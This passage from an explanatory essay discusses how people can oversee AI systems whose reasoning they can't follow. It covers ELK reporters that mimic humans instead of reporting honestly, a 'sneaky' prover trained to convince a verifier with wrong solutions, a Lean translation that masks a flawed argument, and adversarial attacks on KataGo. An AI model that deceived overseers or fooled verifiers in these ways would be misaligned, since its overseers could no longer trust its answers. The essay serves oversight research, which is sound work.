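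One remedy is to penalise complicated reporters during training. This is meant to favour a translator, which needs only a definition of each concept, over a human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But as the predictive system grows, the definitions can become longer than that model. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising the time a reporter takes to compute its answer, and couldn't rule out that this would work with the right training data. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also published their report, describes a way around several later proposals. A reporter could make its answers depend on the system's internal state without translating it, by using the state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among the situations a person would consider possible.

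The researchers invented these failures to help find a method that works even in the worst case, so the examples don't show how often real systems would fail this way. The researchers also limit how much computation the method can use, because developers may not use one that needs far more than the system it oversees. Christiano and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train.

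But the vault's owner doesn't need a full explanation. An honest "no" to the question about the diamond is enough to stop the plan, even if nobody understands how the theft would work. Similarly, a hospital could ask whether a chest drain influenced a diagnosis. The answer would use only familiar terms, even if the rest of the model's reasoning relied on concepts that have no names. The owner and the hospital would still need a way to know that the answer is honest.

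### Paying for answers people can check

Developers could accept a less accurate system in return for answers that people can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. They first rewarded a language model only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

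To keep the solutions readable, the researchers trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones. The prover is then trained in two roles. It earns rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. Solutions from both roles are added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the verifier learns to catch subtler mistakes.

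Write V′ for a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem. In the helpful role, the reward is

- V′ if the solution is correct and V′ is above zero
- −V′ if the solution is incorrect and V′ is above zero
- −1 if V′ is zero or less.

In the sneaky role, the first two rewards are swapped. In the helpful role, a correct solution that convinces the verifier less than average earns −1, which is lower than the −0.4 earned by an incorrect solution with a V′ of 0.4. This reward may therefore sacrifice some accuracy for persuasiveness. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went less well, possibly because they hadn't found the best settings.

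By the end of training, contractors could check the helpful solutions as well as the original model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. But the prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a "legibility tax".

The method also failed when the gap in ability between prover and verifier was too large or too small. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation, the prover was both weak and hard to read. When the two were the same size, the prover was accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a very weak verifier can't check the work at all, although they couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause of the first result. If they are right, the method may fail for a system that is too far ahead of whoever checks it.

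These problems had known answers, which the training used to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Nobody has an answer key for questions that only the system can solve. The requirement was also weaker than a rule allowing only approved reasons, because a solution could use a trick no mathematician had seen before, as long as a reader could check each step. The solution didn't have to describe how the model found the answer, either. Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting a model think however works best and then write a separate proof for people to check, which might avoid the tax.

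The Chinese company DeepSeek tested a simpler requirement, that a model write its reasoning in one language, because its reasoning models tended to mix languages during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the effect of rewarding a seven-billion-parameter model for keeping to one language. The reward kept the language consistent throughout training, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more. With the reward, performance was about the same in maths and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek considered this loss acceptable for more readable text, but reasoning in a single language can still be hard to follow or leave out what determined the answer.

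The loss in capability might depend on which language people require the model to reason in. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested a larger DeepSeek model on logic puzzles in several languages. On puzzles with two characters, the model was right 95% of the time in English, 81% in French and 45% in Arabic. With eight characters, the figures were 70%, 60% and 25%. These results show that the model's ability varies with the language of the question, but they don't measure how much it would lose if it had to reason in Arabic.

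*Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports accuracy and language consistency for several models in eight languages. One small model, Phi-4-mini-instruct, kept its reasoning and answers in the right language for English and Chinese, but its answers often switched to another language when it was tested in several of the others. Figures like these can't isolate how much requiring consistency reduces accuracy, because languages also differ in how much training data they have. Measuring that requires comparing the same model trained with and without the requirement, as in DeepSeek's test.

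### Teaching experts the pattern

If experts learned the pattern a system uses, the system could keep its advantage and the experts could judge its reasons. Schut and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

AlphaZero looks ahead by exploring possible sequences of moves. The researchers compared the sequences it chose with worse ones it rejected, and looked for a difference in the activity of its neural network. Let z⁺ be the network's activity at a position in the chosen sequence and z⁻ its activity at the same depth in a rejected one. The method finds a list of numbers v that solves

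minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every depth

Multiplying v by the activity entry by entry and summing the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. The condition makes this score at least as high throughout the chosen sequence. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it sets many entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

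To find which of the resulting candidates were useful for teaching, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves, on positions that showed a concept strongly, then tested it on new positions of the same kind. This eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because the concepts didn't seem distinctive to AlphaZero's games compared with human ones.

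Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on a few of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The counts below correspond to the percentages the researchers published.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

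All four players improved, from 13 correct answers in total to 24, but their individual gains of five, three, two and one puzzles are small. All four studied AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group to measure how much they would have improved through practice alone. The later puzzles may also have been easier. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their comments but chose another. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying, but missed AlphaZero's move in another puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

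The moves themselves are better evidence that experts can learn from a system that breaks their rules. In one line, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop to get a better position many moves later, rather than an immediate attack. In another, it advanced a pawn near its own king, a plan that a grandmaster called "not natural". Both choices go against accepted chess principles. A program limited to those principles would have missed them, but the grandmasters could appreciate the ideas once they saw how play might continue.

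The players learned the concepts from examples, so nobody had to name them. That avoids the translation problem but makes the concepts hard to use in a formal rule. A hospital can't add an unnamed pattern to a list of approved features, although doctors who had learned to recognise it might be better at judging a model's warnings. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to establish there, where a player can test a doubtful idea on the board, than in medicine.

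Once a pattern has a name, experts can decide whether to put it on a list. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) developed a way for people to name the patterns an algorithm finds, using judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. An algorithm that saw only the pixels of defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. The researchers generated artificial faces that differed in the algorithm's predicted chance of jail and asked people to describe what had changed. According to Bocconi University, more than 30% of the participants in one such experiment identified how well groomed the face was. People also named how heavy the face looked.

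Ludwig and Mullainathan report that demographics and existing psychological research don't explain the new features, and that experts didn't already know about them. But the algorithm predicted judges' decisions, not defendants' behavior. Grooming is a poor reason to jail someone, and a model trained to copy judges could pick up this bias without anyone noticing. Naming a pattern can therefore lead experts to reject it, or give them a possible new sign to test, as naming the slur in the ECG did for cardiologists. The method works only for differences that people can see and describe, and a model may also use differences that they can't.

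### Checking the result without following the reasoning

In mathematics, people can now be certain of a result without understanding its proof. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that it came without a paper for people to read.

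A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found independently.
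3. The code proves exactly that statement, according to two separate comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to several independent checking programs. Two of these programs come with their own formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

Rubinstein (2026) describes another check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 files went through Lean's core checker, which showed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, a group including researchers at Anthropic posted a version about 76,000 lines long, which also passed.

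Experts had to understand the hypothesis, which was stated in their terms, but not the proof. The system could use any proof that the checkers accepted, so it lost no capability, and nobody had to trust the system or its developer.

The check doesn't explain why the theorem is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has posted an unfinished 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, which reduces the hypothesis to 13 other claims but proves none of them outright. Alpöge said that a written version of the proof would be about 60,000 pages long (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

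In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) predicted in August that computers might soon verify a major result that nobody understands well enough to explain. Tao argues that mathematicians also need to "digest" a proof by explaining it, connecting it to other work and teaching it. AI-written explanations don't always help, because they can make hard steps look as easy as routine ones. This removes the signs that readers use to see where to slow down, and that reviewers need when looking for mistakes.

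A check on the result doesn't extend to an explanation that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof that factorised a polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model wrote a valid proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted it, so someone who saw only that result might have thought the original argument was sound.

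Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean estimates require five. Bastounis and colleagues don't say the written argument is wrong, and the Lean check does establish the theorem. But anyone relying on the written argument still has to check it separately. The Riemann proof doesn't have this problem because it came without a written argument.

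Medicine has no equivalent of Lean that could prove from an ECG that a patient will die within a year, so researchers have to wait and count deaths. Suppose a model estimates that one group of patients has a 7% risk of dying within a year and another has a 5% risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need to follow about 2,200 patients in each group for a year. Even then, they would have checked only the average risk in each group, because one patient's survival neither confirms nor refutes a 7% estimate for that patient.

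Treatment can also change the outcome, as it did for pneumonia patients with asthma. And a result from one hospital may not hold at another, whereas a theorem holds wherever it is used. Medical questions are also harder to state precisely than mathematical ones. The Riemann hypothesis is exactly what mathematicians want to prove, but "survived under existing care" is only a stand-in for what a doctor wants to know, just as the camera's picture is only a stand-in for whether the diamond is safe.

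Some medical predictions are easier to check than others. If a model flags possible valve disease from an ECG, an ultrasound can largely confirm or rule it out, even if no one understands what the model detected. Doctors can use the model to choose whom to scan. No such test exists for a prediction of sudden death, so doctors have to rely on the model's record with earlier patients.

### Using disagreement as an alarm

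Experts' rules can help find a model's mistakes even when nobody can check its results or follow its reasoning. A hospital could let a model use any pattern in the data, apply the experts' rule to the same patients, and ask a doctor to review the cases where the model and the rule give different answers.

Using the rule as an alarm keeps the model's answer available and uses conflicts between the two to decide which cases a doctor should check. If the rule could veto the model instead, the hospital would always get the rule's answer on a yes-or-no question, so the model would add nothing.

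In an invented example, the experts' rule is right in 80% of cases, and the model's mistakes are unrelated to the rule's. The table compares a model that is somewhat more accurate than the rule with one that is much more accurate.

| | Model right in 90% of cases | Model right in 98% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that set off the alarm | 26% | 21% |
| Alarms where the model is right | 69% | 92% |
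| Model's mistakes that set off the alarm | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the rule has a veto | 80% | 80% |

In both columns, the alarm flags four-fifths of the model's mistakes. But with the better model, more than nine in ten alarms are false. Reviewers improve on that model only if they are right in more than 92% of the cases they review, compared with 69% for the weaker model. Reviewers who only reapply the experts' rule would always overrule the model, bringing accuracy back down to 80%.

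They therefore need evidence that neither side has used, such as another test or a conversation with the patient. The hospital should also record which side turned out to be right, as Meehl recommended for clinicians who override a formula. If the model is usually right in a certain kind of disagreement, the hospital could stop reviewing those cases and consider changing the rule.

Real alarms would probably catch fewer mistakes than this one, because a model trained on doctors' records may go wrong in the same cases as the doctors' rule, and then no alarm sounds. Tao similarly says that software that screens papers for journals can save experts' time by flagging poor work, but that papers that pass still need a human referee.

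### Strengths and blind spots in Go

The game of Go shows that ignoring experts can be both valuable and dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in one game astonished Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues note that people still discuss it as an example of knowledge only a machine had. A program limited to moves that experts approved of would probably not have played it.

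In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, and 89 to 11 against a stronger version that had also started from human games. The programs differed in other ways, so the scores don't measure the effect of human games alone. For a closer comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was playing better within a day. Ranking the two by how closely they matched experts' moves would have put the weaker player first.

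Researchers later found a weakness in such programs. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a freely available Go program that is stronger than any professional. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It won by leading KataGo to misjudge the safety of a large group of KataGo's own stones, a danger that a competent human player would have noticed, and not by playing Go well in general. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the approach and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without a computer's help during play.

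The weakness was hard to remove. In 2024, researchers from the same group tested three defences, including training KataGo against known attacks. The defences helped against some old attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat them.

KataGo's results in ordinary games did not reveal this problem because ordinary opponents rarely created such positions. A system can be far better than experts on average and still lack something they all know. A simple rule that checked whether a large group was in danger might have raised an alarm before KataGo lost the stones. An alarm for moves that experts would never play would also have gone off at AlphaGo's move 37. A reviewer would have had to allow that move but stop KataGo's blunders, and could have explored both positions on a board before deciding.
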